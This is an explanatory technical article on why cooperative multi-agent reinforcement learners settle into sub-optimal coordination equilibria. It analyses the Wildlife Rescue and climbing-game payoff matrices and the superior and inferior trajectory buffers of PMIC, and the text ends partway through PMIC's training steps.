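# Escaping Sub-optimal Coordination Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning: Superior and Inferior Trajectory Buffers versus Entropy and Diversity Bonuses

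## What is a sub-optimal coordination equilibrium?

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents (such as robots, vehicles, or characters in a game) learn by trial and error to act as a team, and all receive the same reward. For example, robots might map a room together, or wireless beacons might form a routing network (Wei and Luke, 2016, *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*). Because the agents share a reward, they have no conflict of interest, but they can still fail to find the best way to work together. A sub-optimal coordination equilibrium is a joint behaviour that a team settles on because it works tolerably and no single agent can improve it by changing only its own part, even though the team could earn more with a different joint behaviour.

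### Shared reward, separate decisions

A single reinforcement learner observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a number, the reward, along with the next state. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, list two things that such an agent needs: a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state, and a learning algorithm, which adjusts the policy in the light of the rewards. One run from a starting state to an end is an episode. The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of the episode's rewards with later ones counting for less:

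return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95, a reward of 11 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 6.6.

When several agents share an environment, each step's outcome depends on their joint action, the combination of all their actions at that step. The agents usually choose simultaneously, so none can see what a partner does before acting. Their policies together form the joint policy, and the record of one episode (observations, everyone's actions, rewards) is a joint trajectory. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard formal model, in which each agent acts on its own history of observations and actions, while all agents receive the same reward, which depends on the true state and the joint action. An agent can't tell from this reward alone whose actions earned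 it. In an example from Maisonhaute and colleagues, one agent walks away from a resource just as its partner collects another, and the team's reward of +1 reinforces the mistake along with the success.

A single controller that chooses the joint action could avoid the difficulty, but the number of joint actions grows too fast as agents are added. In *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat consider seven agents with six actions each. Separate learners together store 42 action values for each state, while learning values for joint actions requires 6⁷, or 279,936.

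Many current methods compromise through centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, usually in a simulator, the agents can use one another's observations and the full state. Afterwards, each acts on its own observations alone. A common design uses a central critic, a network that estimates how good the current situation is, to guide updates to the agents' policies, and discards it after training. Sharing information during training does not by itself fix coordination failures. Lyu and colleagues prove that a critic with access to every agent's history updates the agents' policies, on average, in the same direction as separate critics would.

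Many methods also keep a replay buffer, a store of past experience that the learning algorithm samples in random batches, so it can use each experience in many updates. *PMIC* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2022), a paper on a method that handles good and bad team experience separately, used an ordinary replay buffer of 300,000 entries on the task that supplies the payoff matrix below. An ordinary buffer mixes episodes that went well with episodes that went badly.

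### When no agent gains by changing alone

The vocabulary of equilibrium comes from game theory, and Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, applied it to learning teams. Hold fixed what all the other agents do. An agent's policy is a best response if no other policy of its own would earn more against them. A joint policy is a Nash equilibrium if every agent's part is a best response to the rest. When the reward is common, one function J, the expected return of the joint policy, serves for the whole team, and the condition on an equilibrium π* is

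J(πᵢ*, π₋ᵢ*) ≥ J(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ*) for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ,

where π₋ᵢ* stands for the policies of everyone except i. The condition covers changes by one agent at a time. Changes that two agents make together fall outside it, and the whole problem lies in that gap.

An equilibrium is optimal if no joint policy has a higher J. In a common-reward game the best joint policy is always an equilibrium, as Matignon and colleagues note, because any deviation that helped one agent would help the whole team. But not every equilibrium is optimal. In Claus and Boutilier's smallest example, two agents have two actions each. The team receives x if both take the first action, y if both take the second, and nothing if they differ, with x > y > 0. Both matching pairs are equilibria, but only the first is optimal. Game theorists call the second Pareto-dominated, which in a common-reward game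 means that another joint policy gives every agent a higher return. A sub-optimal coordination equilibrium is a joint policy that satisfies the inequality above and has a J below the maximum.

### The payoff matrix

Li and colleagues' motivating task, Wildlife Rescue, gives a richer example. Two agents move about a simulated plane with a tiger, a deer and a cat, here A, B and C. An agent that reaches an animal can hold it for a limited time while its partner comes. At the end of the episode, 60 steps long, both agents receive the same reward, which depends on what each has caught:

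| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 1: C** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The matrix above omits the original's fourth row and column, which represent an agent that has caught nothing and contain rewards from −30 to 0. This does not change which of the cells shown are equilibria, but it removes one weak equilibrium, in which both agents catch nothing. The team then earns 0, and neither agent can do better by changing alone.

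The matrix also reduces 60 steps of movement to one choice per agent. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes a game of this form as an environment with a single state and a single step, so reward and return are the same. In the real task, an agent may be able to watch its partner head for the deer and change course, which the matrix does not allow.

Finding the equilibria means checking, for each cell, the best payoff that one agent could reach by changing its action alone. The matrix is symmetric, so six cases cover all nine cells.

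| Joint action | Team reward | Best change by one agent | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A,A) | 11 | to C, for 0 | yes, the optimum |
| (B,B) | 7 | to C, for 6 | yes, sub-optimal |
| (C,C) | 5 | to B, for 6 | no |
| (B,C) | 6 | the agent at C to B, for 7 | no |
| (A,C) | 0 | the agent at C to A, for 11 | no |
| (A,B) | −30 | the agent at B to A, for 11 | no |

(B,B) is the sub-optimal coordination equilibrium. Moving together to (A,A) would raise the team's reward by 4, but an agent that moves to A alone lowers it by 37. The agents can also reach (A,A) through C, with smaller losses, if one switches to C (reward 6), the other follows (5), one moves to A (0), and its partner joins it (11). Every step but the last lowers the reward, so agents that accept only improvements never take this route. Such agents can easily move from (C,C) to (B,B), since the first change to B raises the reward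 from 5 to 6 and the second raises it to 7. Relative overgeneralisation, a preference for actions that do tolerably with many partner actions, also draws agents towards (B,B).

Randomised policies add one more equilibrium, in which each agent plays A with probability 5/16 and C with probability 11/16, for an average payoff of about 3.4. This equilibrium is unstable because if one agent becomes slightly more likely to play A, the other's best response is to play A every time, and if it becomes slightly less likely to, the best response is to play C every time.

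The Wildlife Rescue matrix is based on the climbing game of Claus and Boutilier. Matignon and colleagues reprint the climbing game's entries, which differ from Wildlife Rescue's in one cell. When agent 1 chooses C and agent 2 chooses B, the reward is 0 in the climbing game and 6 in Wildlife Rescue. Both games have the same two equilibria, but only one agent can gain by leaving (C,C) in the climbing game, whereas either can in Wildlife Rescue. Claus and Boutilier ran two learners on the climbing game, with random exploration that declined over time. The pair began by playing (C,C), then the agent that stood to gain switched to B. Its partner later did the same, and they stayed at (B,B).

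The climbing game is still used as a test, sometimes with its actions relabelled. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) and *QSIM* (2026) both give a matrix with the 11 at (C,A). Swapping its rows with its columns and reversing the order of one agent's actions recovers the original matrix. *QSIM* mistakenly lists the cell worth 5 as a local optimum, along with the one worth 7. The cell worth 5 is not an equilibrium, because one agent can raise the payoff to 6 by moving to B. In the benchmarking study, the agents play the game 25 times per episode, so a team that always plays the optimum collects 275 before discounting, compared with 175 for a team stuck at the inferior equilibrium.

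### A worse equilibrium and an equally good one

Teams face a similar-looking problem, which needs a different remedy, when they have several optimal equilibria and must settle on one. Suppose two agents earn 10 if both choose A, 10 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. Both matching pairs are optimal, so the agents only need to choose the same one. Wei and Luke call the failure to do so miscoordination. Matignon and colleagues use the term Pareto-selection problem only when the optimal equilibria are incompatible, meaning that combining one agent's strategy from the first with another's from the second earns less.

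Claus and Boutilier tested this game too. If both agents choose at random, either action is worth 5 on average to each agent, so neither has a reason to prefer one. Once the agents begin to favour whichever action has given more reward, small chance differences grow until the pair agrees. Over 100 runs, learners that ignored each other's actions quickly reached an equilibrium, each one about half the time. Both equilibria give the same return.

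At (B,B) in the Wildlife Rescue matrix, the agents already agree, so a tie-breaking rule would not help. They need to accept a temporary loss and leave an agreement that works for a better one they may never have tried. A central planner who knew the matrix would have neither this problem nor that of breaking ties, since it could pick the cell with the largest reward and assign each agent its action. Garrido-Merchán points out that treating a common-reward game as one planner's decision preserves the optimal value but loses the information about which of several optimal joint actions separate agents will each select.

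Some games, such as Claus and Boutilier's penalty game, contain both difficulties. In that game, (A,A) and (C,C) each give a reward of 10, (B,B) gives 2, a mixture of A and C gives a penalty k of zero or less, and the remaining cells give 0. The risk of mixing A and C makes the safer (B,B) attractive despite its lower reward. An algorithm that scores badly on this game may have failed to agree on one of the two optima or failed to escape (B,B), so the Wildlife Rescue matrix, which has a single optimum, is a cleaner test of escape.

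### Entropy and mutual information

Most of the methods for leaving (B,B) rely on one of two quantities from information theory. Entropy measures how unpredictable a random choice is. For a choice X with probabilities p(x),

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

in bits. An agent that picks A, B and C with equal probability has an entropy of log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. If it picks B nine times in ten and splits the rest evenly between A and C, the figure is about 0.57, and if it always picks B it is 0. As a team settles, then, the entropy of its policies usually falls, and so does the chance that both agents try A at the same moment.

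Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Li and colleagues use it for the global state s and the joint action u:

I(s; u) = H(u) − H(u | s),

where H(u | s) is the uncertainty about the joint action that remains once the state is known. The quantity is high when the team does many different things overall but behaves predictably in any given state. In a game with only one state, such as the matrix above, it is always zero, because there is nothing to learn from the state. So imagine that the game opens half the time by day and half by night, with the same payoffs. A team that plays (A,A) by day and (B,B) by night has H(u) = 1 bit and H(u | s) = 0, hence one bit of mutual information. A team that plays (B,B) by day and (C,C) by night also has exactly one bit, while earning 7 and 5 where the first team earns 11 and 7. And a team that always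 plays (A,A), the best it can do, has none. Mutual information registers how closely joint behaviour follows the state, whatever that behaviour earns, so a method that rewards it needs some further means of telling good coordination from bad.

Three families of methods try to help a team escape from (B,B). Superior and inferior buffers store high-return and low-return joint trajectories separately, and the learning algorithm steers the team towards the high-return ones and away from the others. Entropy bonuses reward agents for acting randomly, so an agent whose partner plays B still tries A and C from time to time. Diversity bonuses reward either agents for behaving differently from one another or the team for having several distinguishable joint behaviours, in the hope that one of these is (A,A).

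## Why do cooperating learners settle there and stay?

Learners drift to (B,B) because each one values its actions by the reward they earn given its partner's current behavior. The best action looks worst early in training, when the partner plays a mix of all its actions.

### From random play to (B,B)

Suppose that agent 2 picks each animal a third of the time. Agent 1 then earns, on average:

- with A, (11 − 30 + 0)/3 ≈ −6.3
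- with B, (−30 + 7 + 6)/3 ≈ −5.7
- with C, (0 + 6 + 5)/3 ≈ 3.7

A contains the best cell in the matrix and has the worst average. C has no cell above 6, but none below 0 either. The matrix is symmetric, so agent 2 faces the same averages, and both agents learn to favour C. (With the omitted fourth action put back, C still comes first.)

The pair does not stay at C. B earns one point more than C if the partner plays B or C, and 30 points less if the partner plays A. So if the partner plays A with probability a,

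reward for B − reward for C = 1 − 31a,

however the partner divides its remaining choices. B overtakes C once the partner plays A less than one time in 31, or about 3.2%. For agents that choose uniformly at random a fraction ε of the time, this happens when ε falls below about 9.7%. Both agents then switch to B and stop at a reward of 7. Claus and Boutilier's learners moved in the same order on the climbing game, as their exploration declined.

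*Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* (Wei, Wicke and colleagues, 2018) defines relative overgeneralisation as agents preferring a sub-optimal equilibrium to the optimal one because each agent's action in the worse equilibrium does better against arbitrary partner actions. B meets this definition narrowly, since its average payoff against a random partner is two-thirds of a point above A's. It does so only because C is in the game, as with just A and B, a random partner makes A worth −9.5 and B worth −11.5, so learners that start at random would move toward the optimum.

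*Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the problem as adapting too cautiously to noisy partners. C is the best reply to a random partner, but this caution is harmful because the partner is also learning. Each agent gives up A while the other is still behaving randomly, and neither has a reason to return to A when the randomness is gone.

### How hard it is to leave

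An agent at (B,B) will move to A only if its partner already plays A often enough. If the partner plays A with probability p and B otherwise, the agent's expected rewards are 41p − 30 for A, 7 − 37p for B, and 6 − 6p for C. A beats B once p passes 37/78, about 47%, but C is better than both at that point. A becomes the best reply only when 41p − 30 exceeds 6 − 6p, or p > 36/47, about 77%.

If the partner mixes A with C instead, A becomes the best reply once p, the probability that the partner plays A, exceeds 5/16 (about 31%). This is also the probability of A in the unstable randomised equilibrium.

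| Partner plays A with probability p, otherwise | B is the best reply | C is the best reply | A is the best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | p below 3.2% | 3.2% to 76.6% | above 76.6% |
| C | p below 3.2% | 3.2% to 31.3% | above 31.3% |

The safe action that first led the team away from A is therefore also the easiest way back to A. The hard part is keeping the team at C, because the agents return to B whenever they choose A less than 3.2% of the time.

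Undirected noise solves only half of this problem. If each agent chooses uniformly at random more than 9.7% of the time, C keeps a higher expected reward than B. But the noise makes the partner choose B as often as A, and the −30 for A against B outweighs the 11 for A against A. If the partner otherwise plays C, A's expected reward is 5 + 5ε below C's, so more noise widens the gap. The team needs exploration that favours A over B.

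### Why policy gradients lead to the worse corner

Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions in whatever direction raises the expected return. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, give a minimal case in which this goes wrong. Two agents, who see everything, each choose a or b. The team earns 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and 0 if they differ. If the agents choose a with probabilities p and q, the expected reward is

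J(p, q) = 2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p − q + 3pq.

The slope with respect to p is 3q − 1, and with respect to q it is 3p − 1. When both probabilities are below 1/3, both slopes are negative, so each agent reduces its use of a until the pair reaches (0, 0), where the reward is 1. If a single controller assigned probabilities to the four joint actions, the expected reward would be linear in those probabilities, with no inferior peak where the controller could get stuck.

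If both agents near (0, 0) try action a with a small probability δ, the expected reward becomes 1 − 2δ + 3δ². The loss from deviating alone is proportional to δ and the gain from deviating together is proportional to δ², so the loss exceeds the gain when δ is small.

The Wildlife Rescue payoffs make this much worse. If both agents are at (B,B) and each tries A 5% of the time, then in 400 plays only one of them tries A about 38 times, which lowers the reward by 37 points each time, and both try it about once, which raises the reward by 4. The average reward falls from 7 to about 3.5. If they raise δ, the probability of trying A, together, their average reward exceeds 7 only when δ is above about 95%.

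In the two-action example, only 2/9 of starting policies lead to the worse corner under gradient ascent with equal, very small steps. The boundary between the two basins of attraction is the line p + q = 2/3, so a pair that starts at 50:50 reaches the better corner. The example proves that a fully informed, fully cooperative pair can get stuck, but not that this usually happens. In Wildlife Rescue, however, the random starting point leads to the wrong equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently strong entropy bonus removes such inferior peaks, though the bonus has drawbacks of its own.

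In a second example from their paper, an agent's limited view causes learning to stop at a point that is not even an equilibrium. The agent must choose left or right without seeing which of three states a partner process is in. At 50:50, the benefit of going left in one state cancels the harm in another, so the slope of the expected reward is zero and the team earns 2/3. Choosing left a quarter of the time would earn 10/13. This trap is weaker, since 50:50 is the lowest point of the reward curve and any sampling noise pushes the agent off it.

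A central critic does not remove the pull towards B because, as Wei and colleagues show, the policy gradient still weights each of an agent's actions by its joint value averaged over the partners' actions. MADDPG (Multi-Agent Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient), a widely used method with a central critic, learns values for joint actions but takes the partners' actions from the replay buffer when it updates a policy. Suppose the partner plays B in nine-tenths of the buffer's samples and C in the rest. A then has an average value of −27, B 6.9 and C 5.9, even if the critic has learned correctly that (A,A) gives a reward of 11.

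Wei and colleagues tested MADDPG on a continuous-action game with two reward hills, one broad and low, the other narrow and 10 points higher. An agent that averages over its partner's actions tends to prefer the broad hill. MADDPG reached worse optima than Wei and colleagues' own method, which searches over joint actions.

### Payoffs that a monotonic value function cannot represent

Value-based methods estimate the return that follows each action and choose the greedy action, the one with the highest estimate. Two standard methods for teams, VDN (Value-Decomposition Networks) and QMIX, build a joint estimate from one estimate per agent. VDN adds these estimates. QMIX combines them with a network whose output never falls when one agent's estimate rises. This monotonic restriction lets agents act separately after training, because their individual greedy actions together form the greedy joint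 action.

The estimate can represent only some payoffs. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call a payoff monotonic if each agent's ranking of its own actions stays the same whatever the other agents do. The payoff in Wildlife Rescue is not monotonic, because an agent's actions rank A, C, B from best to worst when its partner chooses A, but B, C, A when its partner chooses B.

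Tao and colleagues work out what an ideal QMIX, one that always finds the best monotonic fit, would learn from a similar matrix. Its diagonal is 8, 3 and 5, with −12 wherever exactly one agent chooses the first action and 0 in the other cells. With all cells weighted equally, the best fit has a mean squared error of 36.2, and its highest value is at the cell worth 5. The best fit with its highest value at the cell worth 8 has an error of 45.6, so the ideal QMIX learns the first fit instead.

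The same calculation for Wildlife Rescue, over every possible ordering of the two agents' actions, gives this best fit:

| Fitted value (true reward) | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 4.6 (11) | −17.7 (−30) | 4.6 (0) |
| **Agent 1: B** | −17.7 (−30) | −17.7 (7) | 4.6 (6) |
| **Agent 1: C** | 4.6 (0) | 4.6 (6) | 5 (5) |

The error is about 111, compared with 178 for the best fit that ranks (A,A) highest. The greedy joint action is (C,C), which is also where the averages first led. Once the team mostly plays C, most of its data come from that row and column, where B earns 6 and C earns 5, so the greedy choice moves to (B,B).

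Errors of this kind can also affect earlier decisions. *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a two-step game in which one agent first chooses between a safe state and a risky state that gives a higher reward if the pair coordinates. VDN undervalues the risky state, so the agent chooses the safe one and the pair never faces the coordination problem.

More expressive methods do not necessarily escape, because the greedy action influences the estimate that is supposed to correct it. Tao and colleagues call a joint action a stable point if a fit made while that action is greedy leaves it greedy. They examined three methods that loosen the monotonic restriction:

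- QPLEX can represent any joint values, but it has several sub-optimal stable points, and a team that starts at one of them stays.
- Weighted QMIX gives less weight to joint actions that look worse than the current greedy one. For some payoffs the optimum is not a stable point at all.
- ResQ, which adds a correction term to a monotonic estimate, has the optimum as its only stable point, but only a weak one. A team can find it and then lose it.

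The monotonic restriction does no harm in some settings. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) finds that VDN and QMIX misjudge joint values in the climbing game, but argues that their structure suits series systems, in which all components must work at once. In its single-state analysis, VDN and QMIX perform optimally on series systems and sub-optimally on parallel systems, in which one component can stand in for another.

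### Why chance rarely brings the team together

A team that could sample (A,A) often enough would still learn its value. But if two agents each independently play A 5% of the time, the chance that both play it at once is 1 in 400. With five agents, the chance that all play A is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million, and the team may incur the penalty whenever only some of them do.

*Greedy-based Value Representation for Optimal Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula for how often exploration produces the partner actions that a better joint action needs. If each of n agents has m actions and explores uniformly a fraction ε of the time, and the better joint action requires everyone to change, the chance that an agent's n − 1 partners all pick their parts is (ε/m)ⁿ⁻¹. The paper also calculates how much exploration would make every sub-optimal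 stable point disappear under its method, and finds that the required ε approaches 1 as agents and actions are added. The alternative it considers is to leave exploration unchanged and give the rare good samples more weight. In its example with four agents, the weight had to exceed 659, which makes the value estimates unstable.

A method that learns a separate value for every joint action still depends on this sampling. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (2026) tested this in a predator–prey task. Choosing the joint action with the highest learned value helped on a 5×5 grid with faster prey, where the team had tried most joint actions, but slowed the predators down on an 8×8 grid.

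### Failures in larger tasks

The same pattern appears beyond matrix games, most clearly when researchers raise the penalty for failed coordination. Tao and colleagues trained eight agents to capture prey and punished any agent that attempted a capture alone. Every method did well without punishment. As the punishment rose to 2 and then 5, most existing methods learned never to attempt a capture and earned about 0. Weighted QMIX coped only with moderate punishment.

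*CURO* (Shi, Liu and Peng, 2022) varied the number of agents needed for a capture. With eight predators, a reward of 10 for a joint capture and a penalty of 2 for a solo attempt, QMIX and QPLEX failed but weighted QMIX succeeded. When a capture needed three predators instead of two, on a larger grid with 16 predators, all three methods failed. The reason may be that attempting a capture is less often the best reply. With two predators, it is the best reply if the partner joins in more than 1/6 of the time. With three, both partners must join in, so each has to attempt the capture more than about 41% of the time.

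The same paper tested QMIX, QPLEX and weighted QMIX on four maps from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of simulated battles, with an added penalty for losing allies. QMIX and QPLEX learned nothing useful on any map, and weighted QMIX succeeded on one. Earlier work had found that QMIX solves almost all the challenge's maps with the original rewards, which lack this penalty. These results therefore show what happens when miscoordination is penalized, and they don't imply that value-based methods fail at cooperation in general.

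Shi and colleagues tested the policy-gradient methods HATRPO and HAPPO on simulated robots in which different agents control different limbs, and multiplied the penalty for moving backwards by 30 or 100. The larger penalties hurt HATRPO's performance badly, most of all on a four-legged robot, but hurt HAPPO's much less. Both methods improved on most of the robots when the agents first trained with a small penalty, a curriculum that needs no extra buffer or bonus.

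In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) trained pairs of agents on a 5×5 grid with independent PPO (Proximal Policy Optimisation, a common policy-gradient method). Two agents who caught a stag together earned 25 each, an agent that reached a plant earned 2, and an agent that met the stag alone lost 1. In three of the four versions where the stag moved at random, the pairs settled on collecting plants, for a combined reward of about 4 out of a possible 50. Training for longer, up to 12,000 iterations, and searching over the learning settings did not help. Agents that first trained without a reward for plants later earned far more in the same three versions, so better strategies could be learned.

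The agents had individual rewards, so this is not strictly a shared-reward task. The payoffs alone do not explain the result, because hunting is the better choice if the partner hunts more than about 12% of the time, a much lower threshold than any in Wildlife Rescue. A single policy that controlled both agents also did poorly in the same three versions. Part of the difficulty must therefore be finding the coordinated behaviour at all, since the two agents have to reach a moving target at the same moment before either can learn that hunting is worthwhile.

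## How do superior and inferior trajectory buffers work, and what did their tests show?

PMIC (Progressive Mutual Information Collaboration), the main method built on superior and inferior buffers, rewards the team for behaving as it did in good episodes and penalizes it for behaving as it did in bad ones. Li and colleagues designed it to correct earlier methods that reward agents for coordinating regardless of the return this produces.

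### Rewarding correlation can strengthen a poor convention

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2020) introduced one of these earlier methods, VM3-AC (Variational Maximum Mutual Information Multi-Agent Actor-Critic), in *A Maximum Mutual Information Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. It adds a bonus for the mutual information between each pair of agents' actions, given the state. Agents that choose independently in a known state would earn no bonus, because one agent's action reveals nothing about another's. VM3-AC therefore gives all the agents the same random vector z during training. If z were a fair coin flip, and two agents both played A on heads and B on tails, each agent's action would reveal the other's, and their mutual information would be one bit.

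The exact bonus depends on the probability of one agent's action given another's, which is hard to compute. VM3-AC trains a network q to predict it and uses a lower bound instead:

I(aᵢ; aⱼ | s) ≥ H(aⱼ | s) + E[log q(aⱼ | aᵢ, s)]

The first term on the right is an ordinary entropy bonus. The second rewards agents for being predictable to one another, so they earn the most by varying their behaviour together.

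In the Wildlife Rescue matrix, a team that always plays (B,B) gets no bonus. If one agent starts trying A at random, its entropy rises, but its partner's action doesn't help predict when it will try A, so the loss of predictability cancels the gain and the bonus stays at zero. The bonus rewards only changes that the agents make together, and it rewards good and bad ones equally. A team that uses z to alternate between (B,B) and (C,C) gets a bonus of one bit and an average reward of 6. If a bit is worth more than one point of reward, this team outscores one that always plays (B,B), although it catches worse animals.

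*Signal Instructed Coordination in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2019) introduces SIC, which also relies on a shared random signal drawn at the start of each episode. The signal allows coordination that agents can't achieve by choosing independently. For example, two cars at a junction can't ensure that exactly one goes, with each going half the time, unless they share a signal such as a traffic light. SIC rewards the mutual information between the signal and the joint policy, using a network that predicts the signal from the state and the joint action. Here too, the reward depends on how closely the agents follow the signal, not on the task reward they get by following it.

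Li and colleagues trained VM3-AC, SIC, PMIC and plain MADDPG on Wildlife Rescue with 10 random seeds, then ran 1,000 episodes per seed. VM3-AC and SIC ended in sub-optimal joint behaviours more often than PMIC did. Under the correlation measures that VM3-AC and SIC use, catching B or C together sometimes scored higher than catching A together. Separately, Li and colleagues added a mutual-information bonus to MADDPG without sorting experience, and found that it made MADDPG worse on tasks where rewards are rare. They suggest that the bonus then influences learning more than the task reward does, so agents quickly settle on whatever coordination they find first.

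Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *A Variational Approach to Mutual Information-Based Coordination for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, report that VM3-AC beat MADDPG, an entropy-only method and two other mutual-information methods on simulated tasks such as several walkers acting together and predators chasing prey. Early in training on one predator task, its agents explored in pairs, as the task required, while agents with only an entropy bonus spread out separately. These tasks are hard mainly because agents rarely coordinate by chance, whereas in Wildlife Rescue agents coordinate easily but often on the wrong animal.

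### PMIC's measure of coordination

PMIC measures coordination by I(s; u), the mutual information between the state and the joint action. Li and colleagues split its second part, H(u | s), in two, which gives three entropy terms:

I(s; u) = H(u) − H(uᵢ | s) − H(u₋ᵢ | uᵢ, s)

- H(u) is high when the team does many different things over the course of its experience.
- H(uᵢ | s) is low when agent i behaves predictably in a given state.
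- H(u₋ᵢ | uᵢ, s) is low when the state and agent i's action together make the other agents' actions predictable.

SIC's reward has the same three terms, with the random signal in place of the state. Using the state means that the agents need no shared signal after training and that the team needs only one estimate however many agents it has, whereas VM3-AC's pairwise bonus would need 276 estimates for 24 agents. The first advantage is smaller than it looks, since Kim and colleagues found that VM3-AC can replace its random vector with zeros after training with almost no loss in return. With two, three and four predators, the returns were 409, 743 and 1,147 with zeros, against 413, 734 and 1,123 with the shared vector.

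Li and colleagues interpret the third term as the correlation between agents, but this is doubtful for a single fixed joint policy. If each agent chooses from its own observation and the state determines these observations, the agents' choices are independent given the state, which is why Kim and colleagues added a random vector. The third term then measures only how predictable the other agents are individually. PMIC, however, estimates its measure from stored data that mixes many stages of training. If both agents headed for the tiger in one period and for the deer in another, their stored actions are correlated even in the same state.

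### Sorting the episodes

After each episode, PMIC compares the episode's return R with two numbers. One is the average return of the most recent M episodes, R̄. The other is the lowest return in the superior buffer, R_low. The episode goes into the superior buffer if

R > max(R_low, R̄)

and into the inferior buffer otherwise. When the superior buffer is full, each new episode replaces the one with the lowest return, so the quality of the buffer only rises. The inferior buffer instead discards its oldest episode, because the team most needs to avoid its recent bad habits.

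Both buffers hold 1,000 entries on most of the small simulated tasks, 6,000 on Wildlife Rescue and 5,000 on the robot tasks. On StarCraft, the superior buffer holds 500 and the inferior one 3,000. Li and colleagues tried sizes from 100 to 10,000 and found that both extremes hurt performance. A small buffer represents the behaviour it stores poorly, and a large superior buffer keeps old, mediocre episodes for too long.

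An episode with a high return can still include parts that went badly, so on the robot tasks PMIC sorts 50-step segments by their reward instead of sorting whole episodes.

### Are the estimators true bounds?

PMIC trains one neural network on each buffer. The superior buffer's network uses MINE (Mutual Information Neural Estimation), and Li and colleagues describe its output as a lower bound on the mutual information, which they want to raise. The inferior buffer's network uses CLUB (Contrastive Log-ratio Upper Bound), and they describe its output as an upper bound, which they want to lower. Raising a lower bound guarantees a minimum amount of mutual information, and lowering an upper bound guarantees a maximum.

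Both methods compare real pairs, a state and the joint action that the team took in it, with shuffled pairs, a state and a joint action from some other step. In the original method, from *MINE* (2018), a network T gives each pair a score, and the estimate is

E_real[T] − log E_shuffled[e^T]

PMIC's formula is different:

E_real[−sp(−T)] − E_shuffled[sp(T)], where sp(x) = log(1 + eˣ)

This is the Jensen-Shannon objective that Hjelm, Fedorov and colleagues (2018) give as an alternative to the original in *Learning deep representations by mutual information estimation and maximization*. It trains T as a classifier that separates real pairs from shuffled ones. Since sp is always positive, both parts of the formula are negative and the estimate can never exceed zero. Mutual information is never negative, so the estimate is a valid lower bound but not a useful one. The bound is not tight for this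 formula, although Li and colleagues call it tight in their conference slides.

CLUB trains a network to predict the joint action from the state. Its estimate is the network's average log-probability for real pairs minus its average for shuffled pairs. *CLUB* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2020) proves that this is an upper bound on the mutual information between state and joint action when the predicted probabilities are exactly right. When they are not, the estimate is still an upper bound if the network's predictions are closer to the real pairs than to the shuffled ones. Otherwise, it is off by less than the network's prediction error.

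These numbers can differ widely in the day-and-night version of the matrix game. Suppose one team plays (A,A) by day and (B,B) by night 95% of the time and does the reverse otherwise, while another picks one of the two joint actions at random, whatever the time of day. The values below are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (one bit is about 0.69 nats), and assume perfectly trained networks.

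| | Team that ignores the time of day | Team that follows it 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| True mutual information | 0 | 0.49 |
| Original MINE | 0 | 0.49 |
| PMIC's MINE formula | −1.39 | −1.10 |
| CLUB | 0 | 1.32 |

PMIC's formula still rises with mutual information, which may be enough for a reward. *Connecting Jensen-Shannon and Kullback-Leibler Divergences* (2025) proves that maximising the Jensen-Shannon quantity also raises a lower bound on mutual information. *A Deep Bayesian Nonparametric Framework for Robust Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) repeats earlier advice that the Jensen-Shannon version is better for maximising mutual information than for measuring it. Hjelm and colleagues also found it more stable in training than the original and less dependent on having many shuffled pairs. When Li and colleagues replaced MINE with a standard estimator, PMIC performed about equally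 well.

A bigger gap between the theory and the method is that PMIC trains each network on one set of data and applies it to another. Any guarantee for CLUB concerns the mutual information within the inferior buffer, but PMIC uses the network to score steps from its general replay buffer, which holds every kind of episode. Li and colleagues explain the method through resemblance rather than bounds. MINE gives high values to behaviour that looks like the contents of the superior buffer, and CLUB does the same for the inferior buffer. The two networks are therefore better understood as measures of similarity to good and bad experience than as lower and upper bounds on coordination.

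### From the estimates to the agents' policies

At every step, PMIC adds this to the team's reward:

r_PMIC = α · I_MINE(s; u) − β · I_CLUB(s; u)

The weights α and β stay fixed throughout a run. Li and colleagues built PMIC onto several existing algorithms. With MADDPG, training repeats these steps:

1. The agents play an episode, each acting on its own observations.
2. The episode goes into an ordinary replay buffer, and also into the superior or inferior buffer according to its return.
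3. MINE trains on samples from the superior buffer and CLUB on samples from the inferior buffer.
4. The central critic trains on samples from the ordinary buffer, with r_PMIC added to each step's reward.
5. Each agent adjusts its policy towards actions that the critic values more highly.

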